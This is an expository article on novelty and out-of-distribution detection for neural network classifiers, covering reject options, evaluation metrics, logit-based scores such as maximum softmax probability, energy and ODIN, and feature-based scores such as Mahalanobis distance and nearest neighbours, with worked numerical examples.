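# Novelty detection for neural network classifiers: how it works and why it depends on both the data and the classifier

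## Why a classifier needs a way to say "do not know"

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and it then assigns one of those labels to every input, even a photograph of an airplane. Novelty detection adds the answer "do not know" for inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training labels. Those classes are called known classes, and all others are novel classes.

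Much of the research on novelty detection is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Strictly, an input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and OOD if it comes from anywhere else. In practice, many researchers test on novel classes and call those OOD. Another name, open-set recognition, is often used for a harder test, in which the novel classes come from the same dataset as the known ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) mentions a food-sorting line where foreign material, possibly an allergen, turns up among the products. A classifier without a "do not know" answer labels that material as one of the foods.

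### How the classifier arrives at a class

The usual classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, h, turns an input x (the pixel values of an image, say) into a list of numbers h(x), its features, through many layers of computation. After it comes a single linear layer, g. For each known class, g multiplies the features by a set of weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and so produces one raw score, the logit. With K known classes there are K logits:

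z = g(h(x)) = W h(x) + b

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest p_k. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division into h and g to sort existing detectors into two large families, those that work on the features and those that work on the logits.

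Softmax divides each class's numerator by the sum of all the numerators, so the K probabilities add up to one for any input x. This is a problem for novel inputs because no probability is left for "none of these". With two classes, the more probable one gets at least 0.5 even if the input is random noise. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and logits of −8 and −10 give the same probabilities, although both classes score far lower.

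In practice, classifiers do not split the probability evenly between classes when given a novel input, although Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) describe this as the ideal case in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*. The ordinary training loss measures only how well the network classifies known classes, so the network never learns to lower its confidence on novel inputs, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box*. In Li and colleagues' airplane example, if the image happens to contain the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier can label it with high confidence, although an airplane looks like neither. Even an even split would be hard to interpret, since a blurred photograph of a real cat can also produce one.

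### A score and a threshold

The standard remedy leaves the classifier's own answer in place and puts a check in front of it. For each input the system computes a score S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs and low for novel ones, and compares it with a threshold λ:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, accept: output the class with the largest logit;
- if S(x) < λ, reject: answer "do not know".

A score S and its threshold together make a detector. Roady and colleagues write rejection as an extra class, K+1, but the network needs no extra logit for it because the rejection comes from S alone. The simplest choice of S is the largest softmax probability, which varies with the input but can never mean "none of these". Other scores use distances between features or the activations of several layers. A monitor that gives only a yes or a no fits the same rule, with scores of 1 and 0.

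Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that an engineer attaches them to a trained classifier without retraining it. Krumpl and colleagues list two advantages of this approach. The classifier keeps its accuracy on known classes, and nobody has to supply examples of novel inputs, which by definition are unknown before deployment.

### From the reject option to open-set recognition

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived an optimum rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. The rule rejects an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the system rejects an input that has a 0.55 probability of being a cat and a 0.45 probability of being a dog. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but raises the rejection rate. The rule is optimum because no other rule rejects fewer inputs at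 the same error rate.

Chow's rule is optimal under the assumption that all the classes and their probabilities are known beforehand. It therefore handles inputs that fall between known classes, but not inputs from outside them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls rejection in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) places ambiguity rejection in regions where the label is ambiguous and novelty rejection in regions with little or no training data.

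Work on face recognition met the second case early, because a camera at a door photographs people who are not in the database. Evaluation protocols there used an operating threshold that the best match had to reach before the system reported an identity. But it was only in 2013 that Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Their starting point was the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a plane. Everything on one side of the plane gets the label "dog", including points enormously far from any dog in the training data. They call the region far from the known data open space, and define the open space risk of a recogniser f as a ratio:

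R_O(f) = (volume of open space that f labels as the class) / (total volume that f labels as the class)

Open-set recognition then means finding an f that minimises this risk plus a weighted term for errors on the training data. With a single plane, the ratio approaches 1 as the region considered grows, because almost all of a half-space lies far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues added a second, parallel plane, so the label covers only the slab between the two. The slab's share of a ball shrinks towards zero as the ball grows.

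The linear layer g of a neural network has the same weakness as the single plane. Its K regions cover all of feature space, so the layer assigns every point, however remote, to a known class. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain why a threshold on ambiguity does not fix this. Where confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes, a novel input far from that boundary gets a wrong label with very high confidence, so Chow's rule would reject it last.

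### Novel classes, changed conditions and plain errors

"Inputs the classifier cannot handle" covers at least three different things. The first is inputs from a novel class, for which no answer the classifier can give is right. The second is covariate shift, where inputs look different but still belong to known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y|x) between an input and its label does not. The third is the classifier's own errors, which can occur on ordinary inputs.

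For a cat-or-dog classifier with only daytime photographs in its training data, the ideal detector for each task would behave as follows.

| Input and the classifier's answer | Detecting novel classes | Detecting covariate shift | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime cat, "cat" | accept | accept | accept |
| Daytime cat, "dog" | accept | accept | reject |
| Night-time cat, "cat" | accept | reject | accept |
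| Night-time cat, "dog" | accept | reject | reject |
| Airplane, either answer | reject | not at issue | reject |

Each task also has degrees, which *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is a form of covariate shift, because "ape" is still the right answer. A meerkat is near OOD because it belongs to a novel class but is still an animal, while a house number is far OOD.

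### Which of these should a safety monitor catch?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor for a safety-critical system should aim to catch the classifier's errors. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope. One of their reasons is that "out of distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, by factors from 1 to 4, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. At a factor of 2 the network still classified four in five images correctly, so it is unclear whether a good OOD detector should reject images brightened by that much.

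Their other argument concerns familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true "ID" and "OOD" labels, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In at least half of the 18 scenarios with novel classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors.

That figure depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 known inputs and 10,000 novel ones, and is wrong on 6% of the known inputs. A perfect novelty detector misses those 600 errors but catches the 10,000 novel inputs, or 94% of all 10,600 errors. With only 1,000 novel inputs, it still misses the same 600 errors and catches 1,000 of 1,600, or 63%. The experiment thus establishes that novelty detection cannot make a system safe by itself, though the exact percentage adds little to that finding.

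Jaeger and colleagues reach a similar position by looking at how detection methods are evaluated. Most papers on OOD detection that include a classification task say their main purpose is to detect the classifier's failures, but they test against an "outlier label" that ignores whether the classifier was right. When Jaeger and colleagues tested against a "failure label" instead, on a range of datasets and shifts, no method from the literature beat softmax scores across the whole range. Methods from OOD research did best on far novel classes, but they had almost no advantage on near ones, and softmax scores did much better under covariate shift. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also focuses on errors, and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the inputs came from.

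There is still a good case for treating novelty as a separate target. Guérin and colleagues grant that it is the better-defined part of OOD detection, since an input is novel if its true class is missing from the classifier's list. A dinosaur, for example, is novel to any network trained on CIFAR-10. Some cases remain awkward, such as an image so corrupted that it may no longer deserve any label. But their main complaint, about rejecting valid answers, does not apply to novel classes, because a classifier has no valid answer to give for them.

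The two kinds of failure also call for different repairs. Hodge and colleagues use the concept of an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a safety case holds. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car built for the European market, while a European sign that the network failed to learn lies inside it. Better training on the existing classes could fix the failure on the European sign, but the Chinese sign requires either a new class or a limit on where the car drives. A system that is to learn new classes over time also has to find the novel inputs first, and a general error alarm does not distinguish them from mistakes on known classes. Li and colleagues similarly object to treating uncertainty about which known label fits and uncertainty about whether any known label fits as one quantity.

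Using errors as the target also makes comparisons harder, because every change of classifier changes which inputs the monitor should reject. Jaeger and colleagues note that a method that alters the classifier in effect creates its own test set, and may look better only because the altered classifier makes more mistakes that are easy to detect. They deal with this by scoring the classifier and detector together. If the target is novelty, the correct answers stay the same when the classifier changes, so one can examine what the classifier contributed. A complete safety monitor probably needs to catch both novelty and errors, but that is no reason to measure them together.

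### Measuring a detector

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false warning is a known-class input that it rejects, and a missed novelty is a novel input that it accepts. Raising λ gives more false warnings and fewer missed novelties. These names avoid confusion, because "false positive" can mean either error. Henzinger and colleagues treat novelties as the positives, so for them a false positive is a known input that the monitor rejects. Roady and colleagues, and Krumpl and colleagues, treat known inputs as the positives, so for them it is a novel input that the detector accepts.

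To compare scores without choosing a threshold, most authors report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of novel inputs accepted as the threshold λ varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a score that separates known from novel inputs perfectly and 0.5 for random guessing.

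If five known inputs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four novel inputs score 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, there are 20 pairs of one known and one novel input. One known input scores above 0.97, four score above 0.70, and all five score above both 0.50 and 0.40. The known input therefore scores higher in 1 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 15 pairs, and the AUROC is 15/20 = 0.75.

FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted at a single operating point, the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. Its "false positives" are novel inputs mistaken for known ones. Accepting four of the five known inputs here would reach only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept all five. It then also accepts two of the four novel inputs, those scoring 0.97 and 0.70, which gives an FPR95 of 0.5. The measure is sensitive to the lowest-scoring known inputs. If the lowest had scored 0.45 instead of 0.60, the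 AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, while the FPR95 would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

Neither number reflects how rare novel inputs are in use, which is usually unknown. Suppose 10 inputs in 1,000 are novel and the detector runs at the 95% threshold with an FPR95 of 0.5. It will raise about 50 false warnings and catch 5 novel inputs, so only about one warning in eleven is correct. A single AUROC also doesn't show whether a score detects novelty or only the classifier's mistakes. To check this, Krumpl and colleagues also compare novel inputs separately with the known inputs that the classifier gets right and with those it gets wrong. If a score separates novel inputs only from the correctly classified ones, it is mostly detecting errors.

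An AUROC applies only to a particular combination of known classes, novel inputs, classifier and score. Krumpl and colleagues kept the known data and network architecture fixed, trained 56 classifiers in different ways, and tested 21 detectors on each. The results depended strongly on which detector was used with which classifier, and no detector was best in every case. A high AUROC on one benchmark therefore doesn't show how much the success depends on the data (how the novel inputs differ from the known ones), on the classifier and the features it has learned, or on the combination of the two.

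## Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier computes its K logits before it predicts a class, so calculating a score from them takes almost no extra computation. Every detector in this family reduces the logits to one number. The detectors differ in which information they discard, and how much that matters depends on the classifier.

### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest softmax probability as a score:

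S(x) = max_k p_k

The argument for using the top probability as a score is empirical rather than theoretical. Classifiers tend to give a higher top probability to inputs they classify correctly than to inputs they get wrong or inputs from another dataset. A detector needs only this ordering, so it can work even when the probabilities themselves are far off. A network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but it usually gave real digits a higher one, so the AUROC for digits against noise was still 0.90.

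The first AUROCs were high where the novel inputs looked very different from the known ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, and 0.91 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They measured 0.75 for a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and given posts on five others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a model of p(y|x), the label given the input, can detect such inputs without a model of p(x), the distribution of the inputs.

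### What softmax discards

Because softmax discards the overall level of the logits, adding the same number to every logit leaves the maximum probability unchanged. Two other scores keep that level. One is the maximum logit, max_k z_k. The other is the energy score:

S(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score is a smoothed maximum of the logits. It is just above the largest logit when one class dominates, and exceeds it by log K when all K classes tie. Here are the three scores for three inputs to a three-class classifier.

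| Logits | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.498 | 5 | 5.70 |

Each logit in the second row is 3 less than the corresponding logit in the first. The maximum probability is 148.4/152.1, or about 0.976, in both rows, although the second input has much weaker evidence for every class. The input in the bottom row has strong evidence for two classes at once, as a photograph of a husky might if the classifier has classes for both huskies and malamutes. A threshold of 0.9 on the maximum probability would reject this input and accept the second, despite the second's weak evidence.

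*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommends the maximum logit because of classes that look alike, such as huskies and malamutes. CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes, but ImageNet-1K has a thousand, many of them hard to tell apart. When the probability spreads over several similar classes, even a familiar image gets a low maximum probability. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902. For a network trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs in 365 classes, it raised the average from 0.76 to 0.86.

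Most of that gain came from far OOD inputs. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 on computer-generated blobs and from 0.65 to 0.79 on textures, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 on Places69, a set of photographs of other kinds of scenes. The maximum logit fixes the scoring of ambiguous known inputs, but it can't help much if a novel scene produces logits as large as a known one.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the energy score. Their "energy" has the opposite sign, so low energy means familiar, but the detector is the same. They connect it to the maximum probability through an identity:

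log(max_k p_k) = max_k z_k − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between known and novel inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

In tests of a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of novel images, the energy score cut the average FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, from 51.0% to 33.0%. The improvement over the whole range of thresholds was small. The average AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers.

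Liu and colleagues also claim that the energy score has a theoretical advantage because it is aligned with the density p(x) of the inputs. They reason that the ordinary training loss pushes the score up on training examples. But the loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so one could change every energy score by adding a function c(x) to all K logits, without changing the loss on any example. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, which the energy score depends on. Whether that level is higher for familiar inputs has to be tested empirically, and the answer may differ between classifiers.

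*TriScore* (2026) addresses a related weakness. Some classes get systematically larger logits than others, even when the input provides no stronger evidence for them. An unfamiliar input that resembles one of these classes then gets a high energy score. *TriScore* averages the logits over known data and subtracts this average from each new input's logits before computing the energy.

### Temperature and input perturbation

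Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept softmax but changed what goes into it. Their detector, ODIN, has three steps:

1. Divide all the logits by a temperature T, typically 1,000, before applying softmax. Call the largest resulting probability S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
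3. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and use S(x̃; T) as the score.

The temperature changes which logits count. At T = 1 the maximum probability depends mostly on the closest rivals of the winning class. At a very high temperature it is approximately

S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T)

where z_mean is the average of all K logits. The ranking of inputs then depends on the winner's lead over the average class. Liang and colleagues show a dog from CIFAR-10 whose "dog" logit is close to its "cat" logit but far above those for vehicles. Suppose such a dog gets 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for the other eight classes, and a novel image gets 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. At T = 1 the dog scores 0.88 and the novel image 0.94, which is the wrong order. At a high temperature the leads over the average are 8.2 and 4.5, which puts the dog first.

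This fixes the husky problem in a different way from the maximum logit. It does not recover the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged at any temperature. The inputs with logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3) would still get the same score.

To first order, the perturbation in the second step raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found empirically that this sum tends to be larger for known images than for novel ones with the same softmax score, so the perturbation tends to raise log S more for known images. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse. The step also requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every input.

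ODIN's headline result was a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, for a DenseNet (a common network design) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. With a different design, a Wide ResNet, FPR95 on the same two datasets fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. When Liang and colleagues took the novel classes from the same source as the known ones, by splitting CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 novel classes, the DenseNet's FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

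Liang and colleagues also tuned the method on data that a deployed system would not have. They chose T and ε separately for each novel dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless treats the dependence on novel data as a defect, and modifies the search for ε so that it needs none.

### Arbitrary confidence far from the training data

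Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large class of networks, there is no limit to how wrong a softmax score can be. ReLU is the function max(0, t), which many networks apply to each activation. It consists of two straight pieces, so a network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine. The network's input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are z = Vx + a, where the matrix V and vector a depend on the region.

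Now take any input x and scale it up to αx, with α growing. The input travels outwards along a ray. Each region is convex, so the ray crosses it in a single stretch. Finitely many stretches have to cover an infinitely long ray, so one of them never ends, and from some point on the input stays in the same region. There the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the k-th row of V. Every logit is now a straight line in α, and the line with the steepest slope wins by an ever larger margin. If two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and constants of 0 and 1, the first leads by 0.2α − 1. Its probability is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 50, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

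The proof requires the network to be piecewise affine, which covers ReLU and leaky ReLU activations, convolutions, residual connections and average or max pooling. No region's V may have two identical rows, since the gap between the outputs of two classes with the same slope would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Even with distinct rows, two slopes can tie in exceptional directions, so the theorem holds for almost every x, not all. The inputs must also be unbounded.

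That last condition limits the theorem's relevance to photographs, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It also doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise affine. The theorem is most relevant to inputs such as raw sensor readings, where a fault can produce values far beyond any in the training data.

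Within its scope, though, the result is hard to avoid by changing the score. Dividing the logits by a temperature only means that α has to grow further, and ODIN's perturbation moves the input towards even higher confidence. The maximum logit and the energy score avoid the problem only in some directions. Both scores fall without limit if the largest slope among the logits is negative, so the detector rejects the input, but if that slope is positive they rise without limit and the detector ranks the remote input above all the training data.

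This behaviour results from the architecture rather than from classification itself. Hein and colleagues prove a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

### Doubt about the label is not novelty

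A classifier can confidently label a novel photograph that isn't far from its training data. Li and colleagues (2025) object to all logit-based scores for this reason. They argue that these scores measure label uncertainty, or doubt about which known class is right, and that detectors use it as a stand-in for doubt about whether the input belongs to any known class. Detectors can then flag known inputs whose class is unclear or miss novel inputs that get a confident label, and Li and colleagues tested both kinds of failure.

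The first failure occurs on ambiguous known inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one of the thousand classes, and human annotators have labeled these photographs with the classes they show. Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the thousand. They used five networks, including a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data. The photographs with several labels had clearly higher label uncertainty than other ImageNet images, and logit-based scores separated them from the novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Yet these photographs come from the same distribution on which the classifiers were tested and, in most cases, trained.

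The second failure occurs when the classifier is confident about a novel input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs "truck", about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. They found the same problem when they tested full-sized ImageNet networks on photographs of striped textures, where all the scores they tried performed at about chance.

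These examples show that the failure can happen but not how common it is, because two known classes are an extreme case and stripes are only one category of texture. Li and colleagues ran a broader test of 14 ImageNet networks, using ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The FPR95 averaged 66.5% for the maximum probability, and over 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the probabilities.

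The evidence from language is weaker. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a second dataset for the same task. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so the difference between the datasets is covariate shift, and a detector of novel classes should accept those examples.

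*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) interprets the maximum logit as a measure of how many attributes of the known classes an input contains. On this reading, the score reflects familiarity and has little to do with doubt between labels. This defence of the score assumes that novel inputs contain fewer such attributes than known ones, which may not hold. A network trained only to separate trucks from automobiles may have learned attributes that dogs share with trucks. If a novel input produces the same logits as a known one, no formula applied to the logits can tell them apart. Li and colleagues ran parallel experiments on whether the hidden features would do better.

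### How the scores compare today

Li and colleagues also concede that the maximum softmax probability is "still highly competitive", even on the more demanding benchmarks. The two positions are compatible because a score that measures label uncertainty can still detect novelty wherever the two occur together, as they often do. "Competitive" also describes performance relative to other detectors, so a score that accepts two thirds of novel inputs can be competitive if the others do no better.

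Newer methods still build on these scores. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method for OOD detection. They report that, in their own tests, combining it with several of the next-largest logits, with the number chosen for each model, lowers FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 6.73%.

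Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared a wider range of scores, 22 in all, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. For each setting, they identified the top group of scores, those statistically indistinguishable from the best. With VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, the energy score and the maximum logit were most consistently in the top group for the nearest novel datasets. The energy score remained in the group at middle distances, while scores based on the hidden features led for the farthest datasets. Softmax-based scores did best at a different task, finding the classifier's errors on known inputs.

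"Near" here means nearer than the other test sets, which consisted of scenes, textures and house numbers, so this is an easier test than holding out classes from the same dataset. The comparison also used only known inputs that the classifier got right. This probably favours scores from the output, because it leaves out many of the ambiguous known inputs on which Li and colleagues found these scores weakest.

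The ranking also changed with the network. On pretrained and then fine-tuned vision transformers, no family of scores led on the nearest datasets, although the maximum logit was sometimes in the top group. On datasets at middle and far distances, the leaders were mostly scores that measure how badly a simple model of the known data reconstructs an input's hidden features.

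## Scores from the hidden features

The linear layer g can discard information about an input but cannot add any. In a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, g turns 2,048 features into 1,000 ImageNet logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *ViM* that this loss limits every logit-based score.

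Scores computed from the features h(x) avoid the information loss at the output layer, but they require a description of where the features of known inputs lie. Ordinary training doesn't supply one, because it optimizes the features to separate the known classes, whatever shape each class's cluster has. Most of these detectors therefore assume a shape, and how well they work depends on how closely a particular network's features fit it.

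### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each known class as a Gaussian cloud. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, the average feature vector of its training examples. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how far, and in which directions, features typically spread around their class mean. The detector stores the K means and the inverse of Σ. For a new input it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each mean and keeps the smallest:

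S(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual spread in its direction. Suppose a network has only two features. Dogs average (0, 0) and cats average (0, 10). Within both classes, the first feature has a standard deviation of 4 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Σ then has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new input has the features (0, 4).

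The input is a Euclidean distance of 4 from the dog mean and 6 from the cat mean. About a third of real dogs are further than 4 from the dog mean, because the first feature varies so much, so a Euclidean detector accepts the input. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/1 = 16 to the dog mean and 6²/1 = 36 to the cat mean, which gives a score of −16. If the features are Gaussian, only about one dog in 3,000 scores lower, so a Mahalanobis detector rejects the input at any ordinary threshold. In Euclidean distance, a dog at (8, 0) is twice as far from the dog mean as the input is, but its score is higher, at −8²/16 = −4.

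Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to softmax. If the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities given the features have exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian features, because multiplying every class's density by the same function of the features can completely change the shape of the clouds without changing the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might also follow" a Gaussian, and they support this by showing that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, in Mahalanobis distance, is about as accurate as softmax. That accuracy is evidence that the means are in useful places, but it is little evidence about the shape of the clouds around them.

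The method did very well on small images, partly because of two additions to the distance. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the FPR95 was 67.5% with the maximum softmax probability and 45.5% with the plain distance. Lee and colleagues lowered it to 3.6% by perturbing the input, much as ODIN does, and by adding distances from earlier layers. They tuned these additions on 1,000 known and 1,000 novel images from the test pair. When they tuned on artificially altered known images instead, the FPR95 of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

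*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that the score detects novel inputs almost as well when it ignores class labels and measures distance to the training features as a whole. This casts doubt on how much the classes contribute to detection.

### The failure on ImageNet and its repair

Early results on ImageNet were poor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 87.4% and an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The same network's maximum softmax probability did better, with an FPR95 of 67.0% and an AUROC of 0.82.

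The score seems to have had two separate problems. One was the use of earlier layers. Wang and colleagues tested BiT, a variant of the ResNet, and got an average AUROC of only 0.56 when they included lower-level features, against 0.87 with the last features alone. The other is that the score is unreliable even with only the last features, which most researchers now use. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the score on two transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. A SwinV2-B that classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly had an average FPR95 of 41.6% over five novel datasets, while a ViT-B/16 with a lower accuracy of 84.5% had an average FPR95 of 25.7%.

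Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, ‖h(x)‖. In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly the same length. For example, vectors of 1,024 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1 have an average length of about 32 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The SwinV2-B's feature vectors also have 1,024 dimensions, but their lengths varied far more than they would under its fitted Gaussians, both between classes and within them. In the ViT, the lengths were roughly what a Gaussian model predicts.

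Variable feature lengths cause two problems. First, classes with long features tend to spread more widely than classes with short ones, so a shared Σ fits neither. Second, length starts to determine the score. As an input's features shrink towards zero, its squared distance to class c approaches μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c, whatever the input shows. If the smallest of these values is within the threshold, the detector accepts every input with short enough features. Müller and Hein found that, in SwinV2-B, images with short features scored as familiar whether they were known or novel. Black or single-colour images produce little activation and so have short features, which explains why the detector missed some of the easiest novel inputs. For ten of 17 kinds of synthetic image, it accepted more than 10% of the images.

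Mahalanobis++ fixes this with one change to the method. It divides every feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and the covariance and before scoring a new input.

| Network and novel data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, NINCO | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| SwinV2-B, average of five datasets | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| 44 ImageNet networks, average of five datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
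| ResNet-50 with contrastive training, same average | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 with ordinary training, same average | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B/16 described above, same average | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Eight CIFAR-100 networks, average of six datasets | 52.5% | 44.1% |

NINCO is a collection of novel images from which its makers removed known ImageNet objects by hand. Contrastive training, in the fourth row, pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of other images away. The SwinV2-B also passed all 17 synthetic tests after the change.

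Only three of the 44 networks got worse. Two were ViTs from the same training recipe whose feature lengths were already well behaved, which supports the diagnosis. That explanation does not obviously apply to the third, the ordinary ResNet-50. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the principle behind the distance was sound but the geometry of the raw features was unfavourable.

Normalising the features only partly fixed the problem. On SSB-hard, a set of novel classes close to ImageNet's own, it cut the SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 81.4% to 62.0%, but the energy score had a lower FPR95 on the same network, 47.8%. An earlier fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. It averaged 41.8% over the 44 networks without normalisation, hardly better than the plain distance, and 38.9% with it.

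### Distance to the nearest training features

Sun and colleagues gave up the Gaussian altogether, after a statistical test rejected it for the features of each class. Their detector works as follows:

1. Store the feature vector of every training image, divided by its length.
2. Normalise the features of the new input in the same way, and compute its Euclidean distance to all the stored vectors.
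3. Use the distance to the k-th nearest one, with a minus sign, as the score.

They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A larger k keeps a few odd training images from making nearby inputs count as familiar. The method has to store features from the training images, but a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, with k reduced to 10, worked as well as all of it (an FPR95 of 54.3% compared with 54.7%).

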